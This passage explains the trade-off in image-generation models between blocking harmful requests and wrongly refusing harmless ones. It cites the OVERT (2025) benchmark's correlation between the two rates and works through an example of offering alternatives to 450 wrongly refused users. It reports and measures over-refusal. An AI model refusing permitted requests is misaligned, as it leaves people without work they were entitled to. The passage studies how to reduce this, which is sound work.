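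Real image models show a similar trade-off. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for wrongly refused image requests, reports a rank correlation of 0.898 between how well models rejected harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones. A value of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. SD-3.5-Large refused almost nothing. But DALL·E 3 had the best balance of the five models tested, so better filters can reduce one error without an equal increase in the other.

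Offering alternatives can also reduce the harm from wrong refusals without changing the threshold. If the model offered a drawing to each of the 450 users it wrongly refused at a threshold of 50, and 300 accepted, only 150 would receive nothing. The number of false allows would still be 100, as long as the drawings passed the checks.
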